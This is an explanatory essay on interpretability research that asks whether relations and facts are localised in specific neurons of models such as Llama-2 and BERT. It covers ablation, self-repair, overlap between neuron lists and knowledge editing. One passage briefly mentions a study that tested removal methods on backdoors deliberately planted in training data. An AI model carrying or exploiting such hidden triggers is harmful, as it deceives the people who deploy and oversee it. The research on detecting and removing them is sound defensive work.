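Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later components can partly compensate for its removal, an effect called self-repair. Suppose an attention head adds 2 points to the score of "Detroit", and the experimenter removes its contribution. The residual stream that reaches later layers then supports Detroit less strongly. In response, some later components raise Detroit's score more than usual, and others that normally lower it lower it less. Detroit's final score might then fall by only 0.6 points, and the model would probably still answer correctly.

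Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the component's output adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how much the score changes after ablation, once later components have responded. In the Detroit example, ablation removes 2 points of direct effect but the score falls by only 0.6, so self-repair restores 1.4 points.

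McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays professionally. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, and measured how much every later layer added to the score of the model's preferred answer.

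In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, didn't cause the effect, because they had trained this model without it.

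Self-repair was less regular in individual attention heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of single heads in several model families with their outputs on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the correct token scored higher than before the ablation.

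Part of the repair came from a simple scaling step. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head's output often makes the stream shorter, so the divisor falls to some $S'$ and the remaining scores grow. If the right answer's score was $\ell$ and the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta d$, then

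$$\Delta \ell=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d.$$

If the score is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'=1.02$, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. In the head they examined most closely for this, $S/S'$ was above 1 for every token they tested under zero ablation and for about 91% under resampling.

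This part of self-repair hardly affects an accuracy curve, because the final scaling multiplies the scores of all possible answers by the same factor and so can't change which one is highest. Self-repair can preserve a correct answer only by changing what the later components write.

Individual neurons produced some of that change. Suppose a head adds 1 point to an answer and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. For one head in the original Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the final feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed with the text. For a head in the much smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. An experimenter therefore can't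 prevent self-repair by adding one fixed list of backup neurons to every ablation.

We can't infer from this how much self-repair affects the neurons for company_hq. The two studies mostly concern attention and measure what a component adds directly to an answer's score. A middle-layer neuron that signals "the answer is a city" may add almost nothing directly and affect the score only through the later heads that retrieve the city. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and their measure of compensation doesn't capture repair of such indirect effects.

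Self-repair would be fairly simple to test for in Llama-2. Most of the facts that the 7B model lost when ablation was extended from the top 1,000 neurons to the top 3,000 survived when only the 2,000 lower-ranked neurons were ablated. An experimenter could zero the top 1,000 and check whether the outputs of those 2,000 then favour the right city more strongly than in the intact model. If they do, self-repair is occurring. If the outputs barely change, the answers must have survived the loss of the top 1,000 for some other reason.

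### Tests where the answer is known

In all these experiments, nobody knows where the model holds the relation, so nobody can check the method against a known answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem in their first test by changing a small subset of a model's weights to inject a new piece of information, then checking whether localisation methods could identify those weights. In their second test, they switched off the neurons that each method selected for a text the model had memorised. Their code covers two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

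*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises the results of these methods as showing that localisation can pinpoint neurons that contribute to a memorised text, but that removing them often harms the model's memory of other texts too. A ranking can therefore find neurons that matter to the target without finding a set that serves only the target. This is a reason to trust a ranking like the one for company_hq more as a list of contributing neurons than as evidence of where the relation is stored.

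*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* tested earlier removal methods, including those of Chang and colleagues, on artefacts deliberately placed in the training data, such as noise and backdoors (hidden triggers that cause a set response). Most traded speed against effectiveness. A new method, Balanced Subnet, did better on several measures, so weak results with older methods don't prove that the memorised material can't be separated.

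Even a planted fact has a known location only in a limited sense. The experimenter knows which weights changed, but the model still needs many others to recognise the subject and produce the answer, and ablating those would also make it fail. Zeroing a planted unit also removes whatever the unit did before the fact was planted. Restoring the original weights removes exactly what the experimenter planted, so the ablation can be judged against it.

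A more ambitious approach controls where knowledge goes throughout training. One way is to mask the gradients. For parameter $\theta_i$ and training text $x$, the update becomes

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\theta_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m_i(x)$ is 1 if this text may change the parameter and 0 if it may not. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, uses such masks to localise computation. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which cites it, tries to isolate memorised text while the model trains.

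If someone trained a model in this way to confine headquarters facts to 1,000 hidden units, they could check how many of those units a ranking recovers. The masks might not fully confine the facts, because the model could also learn them in other parameters from texts without a mask. Even if the confinement worked, it would show only that a model can store a relation in a small set of units, not that ordinary training does this.

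Results on memorised text carry over to relations only in part. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes the word-for-word memory of a paragraph as spread over many triggers and entangled with the model's general language abilities, unlike the knowledge of a single fact. Some of the earlier studies it reviews link memorisation to the lower layers, but another reduced it by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers. Both findings could be right if reciting a paragraph takes several steps, and naming a company's headquarters could also take several steps. The evidence that ablation also affects other texts is therefore a reason for caution in work on relations, but the size of the effect could be quite different there.

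A closer test would teach the model a new relation without teaching it any new facts. An experimenter could invent the verb "zorps", meaning "has its headquarters in", and train Llama-2-7B on examples such as "Cadillac zorps Detroit", updating the weights of only 100 hidden units. If the model could then complete such sentences for companies that weren't in the examples, it would be combining the new relation with facts it already knew. The experimenter could rank neurons for "zorps" in the usual way and count how many of the 200 gate and up outputs of the altered units appear in the top 3,000. A random list of that length would contain fewer than one on average. Zeroing the top 3,000 should then make the model fail on sentences with "zorps" but leave it able to answer the same questions in ordinary English.

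## Do these neurons serve the relation itself, and only that relation?

A neuron that serves company_hq itself should matter for any company and any wording of the question. It should also do more than recognise companies or promote city names, since other relations may need those functions too. The held-out test of Liu and colleagues checks only whether the neurons matter for new companies, and its questions use the same templates as the ranking prompts.

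Since every English prompt for company_hq has the same wording, a neuron that responds only to the word "headquarters" would rank near the top and be active on every test question. Zeroing it might well lower accuracy, because the model needs that word to identify the relation. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that some of the neurons matter for questions worded this way, but they might not matter for "Where is Cadillac based?"

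### Questions in other languages

Translating a question changes most of its words but keeps the relation, so it partly tests whether the neurons serve the relation itself. Liu and colleagues translated the held-out questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, then zeroed the 3,000 neurons they had found with English prompts. In the 7B model, accuracy fell in nearly all of these languages, and many relations behaved the same way in the 13B model. Neurons that respond only to English words such as "headquarters" can't explain these errors, because a German question would use "Hauptsitz" instead.

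Some relations are a stricter test than others, because the key word can stay almost the same when translated. These are the key words in the prompts for five of the relations.

| Relation | English | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| company_hq | headquarters | Hauptsitz | sede | siège social |
| person_father | father | Vater | padre | père |
| company_ceo | CEO | CEO | director general | président-directeur général, PDG |
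| landmark_continent | continent | Kontinent | continente | continent |
| person_plays_instrument | instrument | Instrument | instrumento | instrument |

A fall in German accuracy on company_ceo is weak evidence about the role of wording, since "CEO" appears in both languages. The wording for company_hq and person_father differs between the two languages.

The multilingual experiment compares accuracy before and after the ablation, but it has no control in which random neurons are zeroed. The model was generally less accurate in the other languages before the ablation, so many of its correct answers may have scored only slightly higher than the wrong ones. Zeroing random neurons could therefore have lowered accuracy more in those languages than in English.

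Liu and colleagues connect their result with earlier evidence that language models convert text from other languages into a largely English representation in their middle layers. If so, a neuron could respond to the idea of headquarters when the model reads the German word "Hauptsitz". Such a neuron wouldn't depend on spelling, but it might also be active in a sentence about the architecture of a company's headquarters rather than its location.

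The exception is landmark_country in the 13B model, where the ablation destroyed the relation in English but not in German. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the model handles some relations in a language-specific way. But the two prompts also differ in format. The English one ends with "is in the country of? Answer:", while the German one asks which country the place is in and then starts the answer with "Es liegt in" ("It is in"). The ablated model might be unable to give a bare country name after "Answer:" but still able to complete the German sentence. One could test this by giving the ablated model the English prompt "In which country is Namba Station? It is in". If it answered correctly, the template would be a better explanation for the difference than the language.

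### Does a neuron respond to the word or the meaning?

Neurons can be surprisingly sensitive to words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) asks why the same neuron is often active for unrelated ideas, such as a bank that lends money and the bank of a river. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more ideas than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. In this example, the shared word "bank" could also explain why the same neuron is active for both.

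To separate these explanations, they compared pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They took 407 words with at least two senses and measured how similar the hidden units' activations were at the word itself. If $M$ is the average similarity for one kind of pair, their lexical contribution ratio is

$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{M_{\text{same word only}}-M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}}-M_{\text{neither}}}.$$

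A positive ratio means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. The ratio was positive in all nine models, including Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. In the 70B model, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only a meaning, which gives a ratio of 0.45.

This makes it more likely that the list for company_hq contains neurons for "headquarters" or "city", but ablating those neurons may not cause much of the damage. The ratio in GPT-2 fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across its layers, and most of the neurons that Liu and colleagues selected are in the middle layers. Ait Hou and Hwa also ablated neurons that respond to a word regardless of its sense. In GPT-2, this lowered perplexity by 0.07 on sentences with one sense of the word and raised it by 0.17 on sentences with the other. Ablating the same number of neurons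 selective for the second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on that sense and by only 0.10 on the first. The contrast between groups of neurons was weaker in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the GPT-2 results apply to Llama-2.

The same design would work for relations. The prompts would vary the wording and the relation separately, and the experimenter would record which neurons are active.

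| Prompt | Would a neuron for the word "headquarters" be active? | Would a neuron for the relation be active? |
|---|---|---|
| The headquarters of Cadillac are in the city of | Yes | Yes |
| Cadillac is based in | No | Yes |
| The architect who designed Cadillac's headquarters was | Yes | No |
| The chief executive of Cadillac is | No | No |

The experimenter would then zero the neurons ranked with the first wording and test the model on the second. Suppose accuracy with the original wording fell from 60% to 30%. If accuracy on "Cadillac is based in" fell from 60% to 35%, most of the damage would carry over to the new wording, but if it fell only to 55%, most of the damage would depend on the template. Ranking the neurons on five or six wordings together would also help, because a neuron that responds to only one particular word would get a lower score.

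A neuron that only signals "the answer is a city" would pass this test, since the answer to both wordings is a city. Detecting such a neuron would require a different relation whose answers are also cities, such as a person's birthplace, and the twelve relations don't include one.

### How much do the lists overlap?

Each relation has its own list of 3,000 neurons, but nothing in the method prevents a neuron from appearing on several lists. In the 7B model, the lists for person_father and person_mother share 2,053 neurons, and those for person_occupation and person_sport_position share 297. Two random lists would share about

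$$\frac{3{,}000^2}{835{,}584}\approx 11.$$

That baseline is somewhat too low, because the ranked neurons are concentrated in the middle layers. But even two lists drawn at random from the same ten layers would share only about 34 neurons.

The scoring allows this much sharing. The negative examples outnumber the positive ones by four to one and come from the eleven other relations. Suppose each of these contributes equally, and that a neuron is as active on $m$ of them as on the target relation but less active on the rest. With many prompts, its average precision is about

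$$\frac{1}{1+4m/11}=\frac{11}{11+4m}.$$

| What the neuron responds to | Target relation | Other relations with the same property | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a city as the answer | company_hq | 0 | 1.00 |
| Questions about a parent | person_father | 1 | 0.73 |
| Questions about a person | person_father | 5 | 0.35 |
| All questions | Any | 11 | 0.20 |

A neuron that doesn't distinguish fathers from mothers scores 0.73, far above the chance level of 0.20. It would score even higher if the model could name few people's mothers, because few of those prompts would then pass the filter and become negative examples. A neuron for city answers gets a perfect score only because no other relation in the set has cities as answers. If the researchers added a relation for people's birthplaces, its score would fall to roughly 0.75. "Relation-specific" therefore means specific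 only in comparison with the eleven other relations in the set.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the lists for fathers and mothers overlap because the two relations share many subjects, mostly celebrities. Hardly any other pair of relations shares more than a few subjects. But the prompts for fathers and mothers are also nearly the same. Apart from the name, only one word differs between "Ronald Reagan's father is named?" and "Demi Moore's mother is named?" Both relations also concern parents and have people's names as answers.

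For occupations and sport positions, they suggest that the relations themselves are similar, since playing a sport is roughly an occupation. The wording of the prompts could also contribute. All the English prompts for these two relations end in "a?", as in "works as a?" and "plays as a?", and no other relation's prompts do. A neuron that responds to this ending could rank high for both relations, whether or not it encodes anything about jobs or sports.

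### When removing one relation's neurons harms another

To find out whether sharing matters, Liu and colleagues zeroed each relation's 3,000 neurons in turn and tested the model on all twelve relations. They measured the relative drop, which is the fraction of the original accuracy lost and is negative if the model improves. Dividing by the original accuracy makes relations comparable but exaggerates small changes where that accuracy was low. For example, a fall from 40 correct answers to 30 gives 0.25, while a rise from 10 to 12 gives −0.2, even though it involves only two answers instead of ten.

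Some of the damage extends to relations with related meanings. Ablating the person_father neurons also lowered accuracy on person_mother. In both models, ablating the person_pro_sport neurons did a lot of damage to person_sport_position, but the reverse wasn't true. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify someone's sport before it can name their position. That would explain the asymmetry, but the wording of the prompts might too, since one of the two position prompts contains the word "sport" ("In their sport, Ju Yingzhi plays as a?"), while the sport prompts never contain "position". Comparing the damage on the two position prompts would show how much the word matters.

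The number of neurons two relations' lists share can't explain why ablating one list harms both relations while ablating the other harms only its own, because that number is the same in both directions. Suppose that naming a sport requires a group of neurons $A$, and naming a position requires both $A$ and a second group $B$. If $A$ is on the sport list and $B$ is on the position list, the lists may share no neurons. Yet ablating the sport list would harm both relations, while ablating the position list would harm only positions.

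Liu and colleagues also warn that high overlap between lists doesn't necessarily mean high mutual interference. Average precision shows only that a neuron's activity correlates with a relation, so many of the shared neurons may contribute nothing to the answer. Or one relation may depend on the shared neurons while the other has backups.

In the 13B model, overlap and harm do seem to go together for relations that involve location. Company_hq, landmark_country and star_constellation share many neurons there, and ablating the landmark_country neurons strongly affected several of the location relations. The 7B model showed neither the sharing nor the damage. A general idea of location might explain the 13B result, but a common theme is easy to find after the fact. Liu and colleagues also use location to explain why ablating the constellation neurons hurt accuracy on continents in both models,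 which seems rather strained. A better test would predict in advance which new relations ablation should harm, such as the locations of battles or universities, and which it should not.

Outside the location relations, ablating other relations' neurons did less damage in the 13B model than in the 7B model, except to person_mother and person_occupation. The larger model may use more separate neurons for different relations, but 3,000 neurons are also a smaller share of it, so ablating them should do less damage anyway.

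Even a good set of comparison relations can miss harm to other abilities. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) studied the neurons and circuits behind gendered predictions and found that gender stereotypes and facts about gender were severely entangled, so ablating neurons was an unreliable way to remove the bias. Some gender bias benchmarks did not show that the model had also lost factual knowledge. Similarly, if the neurons ablated for person_father also help the model track whether a person is male or female, the model might start to confuse "he" and "she". Questions about constellations or company headquarters would not reveal this.

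### When removing neurons helps

Ablating one relation's neurons sometimes raised accuracy on other relations. In the 7B model, ablating another relation's neurons improved person_mother in five of eleven cases. Ablating the company_ceo neurons slightly improved company_hq in both models. Liu and colleagues call this neuron interference and suggest that some neurons disrupt the model's processing of a different relation. They found it more often in the 7B model and think that a smaller model may have less capacity to represent relations separately.

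The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for shared harm. If the eleven ablations only changed a few uncertain answers about mothers at random, about as many would raise accuracy as lower it, so five improvements out of eleven are unsurprising unless they were large. The result for company_hq is a little stronger because it appeared in both models. But if each of the 132 ordered pairs of different relations had a one-in-four chance of improving in each model, about eight would improve in both by chance.

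Ablating the landmark_country neurons improved performance on landmark_continent in the 7B model but harmed it in the 13B model. Liu and colleagues suggest that knowing the country helps the larger model name the continent, and that interference varies with factors such as how training began and the order of the data. That may be true, but such a flexible explanation is hard to test with only two models.

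Interference is still plausible. The neurons for company_ceo may be partly active whenever a question mentions a company, and they may make people's names more likely as answers. Removing them would then help on headquarters questions if the model had been wrongly answering with names, but not if its wrong answers were other cities. Checking the intact model's answers to the questions that improved would largely settle this.

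Similar effects occur outside factual recall. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers from scratch and looked for neurons selective for semantic roles, such as the agent (whoever performs an action) or the time. Agent neurons were causally important in the smaller models but interfered in the larger ones, while time neurons remained useful at every size. The trend for agents is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues suggest for relations, where interference shrinks with size. The two findings needn't conflict, since the largest of these four models has just over 1% as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, but they make it hard to argue that interference results simply from too little capacity.

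### Relations and the concepts they connect

A neuron on the list for company_hq may respond to companies, whatever the question asks about them. To look for such neurons, Liu and colleagues sorted the facts in the dataset by subject into 11 concepts, such as companies, landmarks and people. They then wrote very general prompts, such as "Lincoln has a", whose continuation depends mostly on the subject. They ranked neurons for each concept as before and compared the top 3,000 with the lists for relations.

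In the 13B model, the largest overlaps were mostly between relations and concepts with related meanings. The list for company_ceo shared many neurons with the list for companies, company_hq with cities, and landmark_continent with landmarks. But most neurons appeared only on concept lists or only on relation lists, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the model represents relations and concepts largely separately.

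The scoring may exaggerate that separation. Relations such as person_mother had little overlap with the concept of a person in the 13B model, and Liu and colleagues think the concept may be too general. However, six of the twelve relations are about people, so a neuron that responds to any person scores only about 0.35 for each of them and is unlikely to be selected, even if it is essential for naming someone's mother. Only two relations are about companies, so a neuron that responds to any company scores about 0.73 and is much more likely to be selected. The number of relations about each kind of subject could therefore produce much of this pattern, however the model organises its knowledge. It wouldn't explain everything, since the person neurons in the 7B model overlapped more widely with all the relations about people.

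Ranking neurons only on prompts about companies would isolate the relation better. The positive examples would ask for headquarters, and the negatives would ask for the same companies' chief executives, founders, products and founding dates. A neuron that responds to any mention of a company would then score no better than chance. A neuron that responds whenever the answer is a city would still score well, so the ranking would also need negatives that ask for a city in some other relation.

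### Are these the model's own categories?

Hirlimann and colleagues conclude that the entanglement between relations is structural and not an artefact of shared subjects, which means at least some of the sharing comes from how the model organises relations. If the overlap between fathers and mothers were a side effect of using the same celebrities for both, choosing different people for each relation should remove most of it. The wording of the prompts could still be a cause, because different people can appear in almost identical sentences.

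If the entanglement is structural, father and mother may be closer to one relation in the model than to two. Suppose the model uses shared neurons to look up someone's parents and a much smaller set to choose between them. Ablating the shared neurons would look unselective because it harms both relations. The same ablation, with the same damage, would look highly selective if the dataset instead had a single relation called person_parent.

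The lists suggest a way to test this. Of the 3,000 neurons for fathers, 947 aren't on the list for mothers. An experimenter could zero only those, then only the 2,053 shared ones, with random sets of each size as controls. If zeroing the shared neurons harmed both relations and zeroing the 947 harmed mainly the father relation, that would support a common lookup with a separate choice of parent. The errors would also be informative, since a model that named Ronald Reagan's mother when asked for his father would still have the lookup but have lost the choice of parent.

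Product_company has the opposite problem, because one label seems to cover several relations. Hirlimann and colleagues got stronger results when they narrowed it to car_company, the relation between cars and their makers, though they call this part of their work preliminary.

If a relation's label covers several kinds of fact, ranking neurons by average precision could miss a neuron that responds to only one kind. Suppose product_company covers five kinds of product in equal numbers, and one neuron is active only for cars. With 100 positive prompts and 400 negative ones, the 20 car prompts rank first, and the other 80 positives fall at random among the negatives. The neuron's average precision is about 0.42, but it would be 1 if the relation were only about cars. On the mixed label, this neuron could rank below thousands of others that respond weakly to every product but have little effect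 on the model's answers. Even if it were selected, zeroing it could affect only the questions about cars, about 10 of 50.

A mixed label can therefore make knowledge look distributed when each part of it is localised. If each of the five kinds depended on its own 20 neurons, an experimenter who knew all 100 could remove the whole relation, but one who ranked neurons for the mixed label might remove thousands and see accuracy fall slowly. Popovič and Färber offer some independent evidence that the choice of relation matters. The performance of their linear classifiers on a relation correlated with how specific the relation was and how connected its entities were.

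But narrowing a relation can make it look more localised than it is. If the experimenter keeps narrowing product_company, it will eventually link one car to one company, and a neuron for Chrysler could then look like a neuron for the relation. The result for car_company would be more convincing if it were stronger than the results for random groups of product_company facts that were just as small and had as few different makers. The model should also still answer other questions about the same cars, such as when a Jeep Grand Cherokee first went on sale. If it failed on those too, the neurons might concern cars in general and not who makes them.

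The same checks matter for any relation that seems to be distributed. A slow fall in accuracy on person_occupation could mean that thousands of neurons help with every occupation, or that facts about politicians, musicians and athletes each depend on their own small group of neurons. To support the first explanation, an experimenter would have to rank neurons separately for each kind of occupation and still find that removing any small set does little selective damage to any of them.

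## Are single facts and entities more localised than relations?

Whether facts and entities are localised affects how to interpret a relation's ablation curve, because a model that has lost many separate facts about headquarters can get the same score as one that has lost the relation company_hq. If each fact depended on a few neurons of its own, a relation might be little more than a collection of separate facts. If one neuron gave the model access to all its information about Cadillac, company_hq could fail one company at a time.

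### A few neurons for each fact

The term "knowledge neuron" comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues' *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They studied BERT-base, an older model with 36,864 hidden units that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Their data covered 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with about nine phrasings per relation, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.

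They scored each hidden unit at the blank by integrated gradients, approximating the integral in 20 steps. For each phrasing of a fact, they kept the units that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the units shared by most phrasings, expecting this to exclude units that respond to particular words.

This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. The number is small by design, because the required level of agreement between phrasings was adjusted for each relation until the average was between 2 and 5. The evidence for localisation comes from changing the neurons' values. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for high activation lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

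Two facts from the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and two facts from different relations shared 0.09. So about three in ten of a fact's neurons were shared with another fact of the same relation. Some of these may be neurons for the relation, but others may just promote an answer that both facts share, such as "Asia".

Dai and colleagues used this overlap to try to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set those neurons' output vectors to zero.

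| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The damage is selective, and the 20 erased neurons are only 0.05% of the hidden units. But BERT contained little knowledge of these facts to begin with. Its typical probability for the right birthplace, calculated as one divided by the perplexity, was 0.07% before the erasure and 0.03% after it. Occupation looks fragile here, while in Llama-2-7B it was one of the hardest relations to damage. This difference may partly reflect the measures used, because perplexity, unlike accuracy, worsens even when a fall in probability doesn't change the answer.

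In BERT, relations don't look much less concentrated than single facts. Disabling twenty neurons lowered the typical probability of a right answer by 27% to 59%, depending on the relation, and disabling four lowered the probability for a single fact by 29%. The averages aren't quite comparable, and the relation experiment had no control in which random neurons were disabled.

### Does the model change its answer?

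A fall of 29% often leaves the answer unchanged. If BERT gave "Detroit" a probability of 60%, the fall would reduce it to 43%, and Detroit would still come first unless another city had more than 43%. Niu, Liu and colleagues made this weakness central to their critique in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024).

They applied the same search to grammar, where right and wrong answers are easy to define. In BERT, the search found one neuron for "these" and "those" in every determiner-noun pair they tested, and another for "this" and "that" in most pairs. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely, including words such as "several" and "both", which were not used in the search. This is a very clear result by the standards of knowledge neurons, but accuracy on choosing between the two forms fell by at most 5.2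 percentage points, from 100% to 94.8%.

Zeroing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with a plural one, so the neuron's role wasn't purely grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that the rest of the model determines the final prediction.

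For facts, an earlier evaluation found that editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In their own experiment, Dai and colleagues succeeded in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. These figures understate how much the old answer depends on the neurons, because installing a new answer is harder than removing an old one. The old answer disappeared in 48.5% of cases in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

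Better editing methods have a different problem, which is that the new answer may not carry over to reversed or reworded prompts. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the weights of one feed-forward layer and almost always installs the new answer. Niu and colleagues used it to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a "toothache", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

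These failures show that the edits change something narrower than a fact. They are weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored, since a successful edit adds a new pattern and can leave the old ones unchanged. Poor results from one set of four neurons also can't rule out a more damaging set that the attribution method missed.

### The same fact in other words

By keeping only the neurons that several phrasings shared, Dai and colleagues assumed that the phrasings of a fact do share neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested that assumption on 27,610 facts from 36 relations in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They found a separate set of neurons for each phrasing and measured the agreement between the sets:

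$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\text{neurons that appear in more than one set}}{\text{neurons that appear in any set}}.$$

Suppose three ways of asking for Cadillac's headquarters give the sets of neurons {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e, f} and {a, g, h, i}. Two of the nine neurons, a and b, appear in more than one set, so the consistency is 2/9, or 0.22. The score is lenient because b counts even though it is missing from the third set.

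A fact failed if its consistency was below 0.1. Chen and colleagues ran three attribution methods to make sure that the result didn't depend on one.

| Model | Facts that fail, by method | Facts that fail under all three | Average consistency of the facts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% | 0.21–0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60–61% | 55% | 0.20–0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82–85% | 77% | 0.16–0.19 |

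The share of failures depends on the cut-off, and nothing makes 0.1 the right one. The last column is harder to argue with. Even among the facts that pass, only about a fifth of the neurons turn up for more than one phrasing. (A significance test in the paper adds little, because it asks whether the passing and failing facts differ in consistency, the very score that separated them.)

Most facts fail a stricter example cut-off of 0.3 across the various relations, so low consistency isn't confined to a few unusual ones. Chen and colleagues speculate that the consistent facts may be those a model has learned especially well, which would fit the suggestion that frequent facts survive more ablation.

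Noise in the attribution could also produce low consistency, so they tested the sets by erasing them. Here are the results for Llama-2-7B. The first three scores run from 0 to 1. Higher scores mean more successful erasure in the first two columns and less disturbance of unrelated questions in the third.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Wording used to find them | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
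|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 3% |
| Consistent | Those for every wording | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 8% |
| Inconsistent | Those for every wording | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 150% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons found with one wording mostly left the model able to answer the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording disrupted its answers to all of them, but also badly damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. A fact that seems to depend on a handful of neurons when tested with one wording may therefore depend on a much larger set across different wordings.

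Chen and colleagues propose that, for these facts, neurons are tied to the wording of the query rather than to the fact, and that attention selects which of them become active. When they suppressed attention scores at the most attended positions, the activations of the neurons tied to the query fell noticeably, while those of other neurons changed little.

The results of their improved editing method don't quite fit this proposal. The method ranks neurons by $0.7\mu-0.3\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's scores across the wordings, so neurons that matter to all the wordings rank highest. On the inconsistent facts in Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.35 on both the original wording and the others, and raised perplexity by only 6%. If a modest set of neurons works about equally well for every wording, then even for an inconsistent fact, the different wordings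 must share some neurons.

Redundancy could also explain low consistency. Several members of the same team have reported that some facts have "degenerate" knowledge neurons, which Chen and colleagues describe as multiple neurons that redundantly encode the same fact. Suppose either of two small groups can supply "Detroit" when the question is about Cadillac. One wording might activate the first group more strongly, and another wording the second. Attribution would then list different neurons for each wording, even though both groups encode the fact. To distinguish this from query neurons, an experimenter could erase the first group and see whether the second takes over for the first wording. It should if the groups are redundant, but not if each works only for its own wording.

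Evidence from larger and newer models is also mixed. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two mixture-of-experts models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the model used more in the languages where it answered correctly than in those where it failed. Switching off about 20 such experts, out of some 6,000, stopped the model from answering correctly in over 40% of cases.

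Twenty experts are a small share of the model but still contain many neurons. In the smaller model, which has 30 billion parameters, they hold roughly 90 million weights. The method also works only on facts that the model can recall in some languages but not in others. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that such knowledge is brittle enough to isolate, but they conclude that knowledge in these models is redundant and widely dispersed. Facts that a model can recall in every language may well be stored in more places.

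### One neuron for an entity

The most striking evidence for localisation concerns entities. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for hidden units that respond to one entity, whatever the question about it. They call these units entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

They started with 200 well-known entities from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Their prompts varied the attribute and kept the entity, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They read every hidden unit at the last token of the name, and converted its value to a score $z$ that measures how far the value is from the unit's average on general prompts. They then ranked the units by

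$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

A unit scores high if it responds strongly and consistently. Because of the square, a strongly negative response counts as much as a strongly positive one.

The formula needs many prompts to be reliable, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two per entity. A unit with $z$ values of 10 and 12 scores 121. A unit with values of 1.00 and 1.01 barely responds, but it scores about 202 because the two values are so close. With around 530,000 hidden units, some coincidences of this kind are likely, so the ranking alone is weak evidence.

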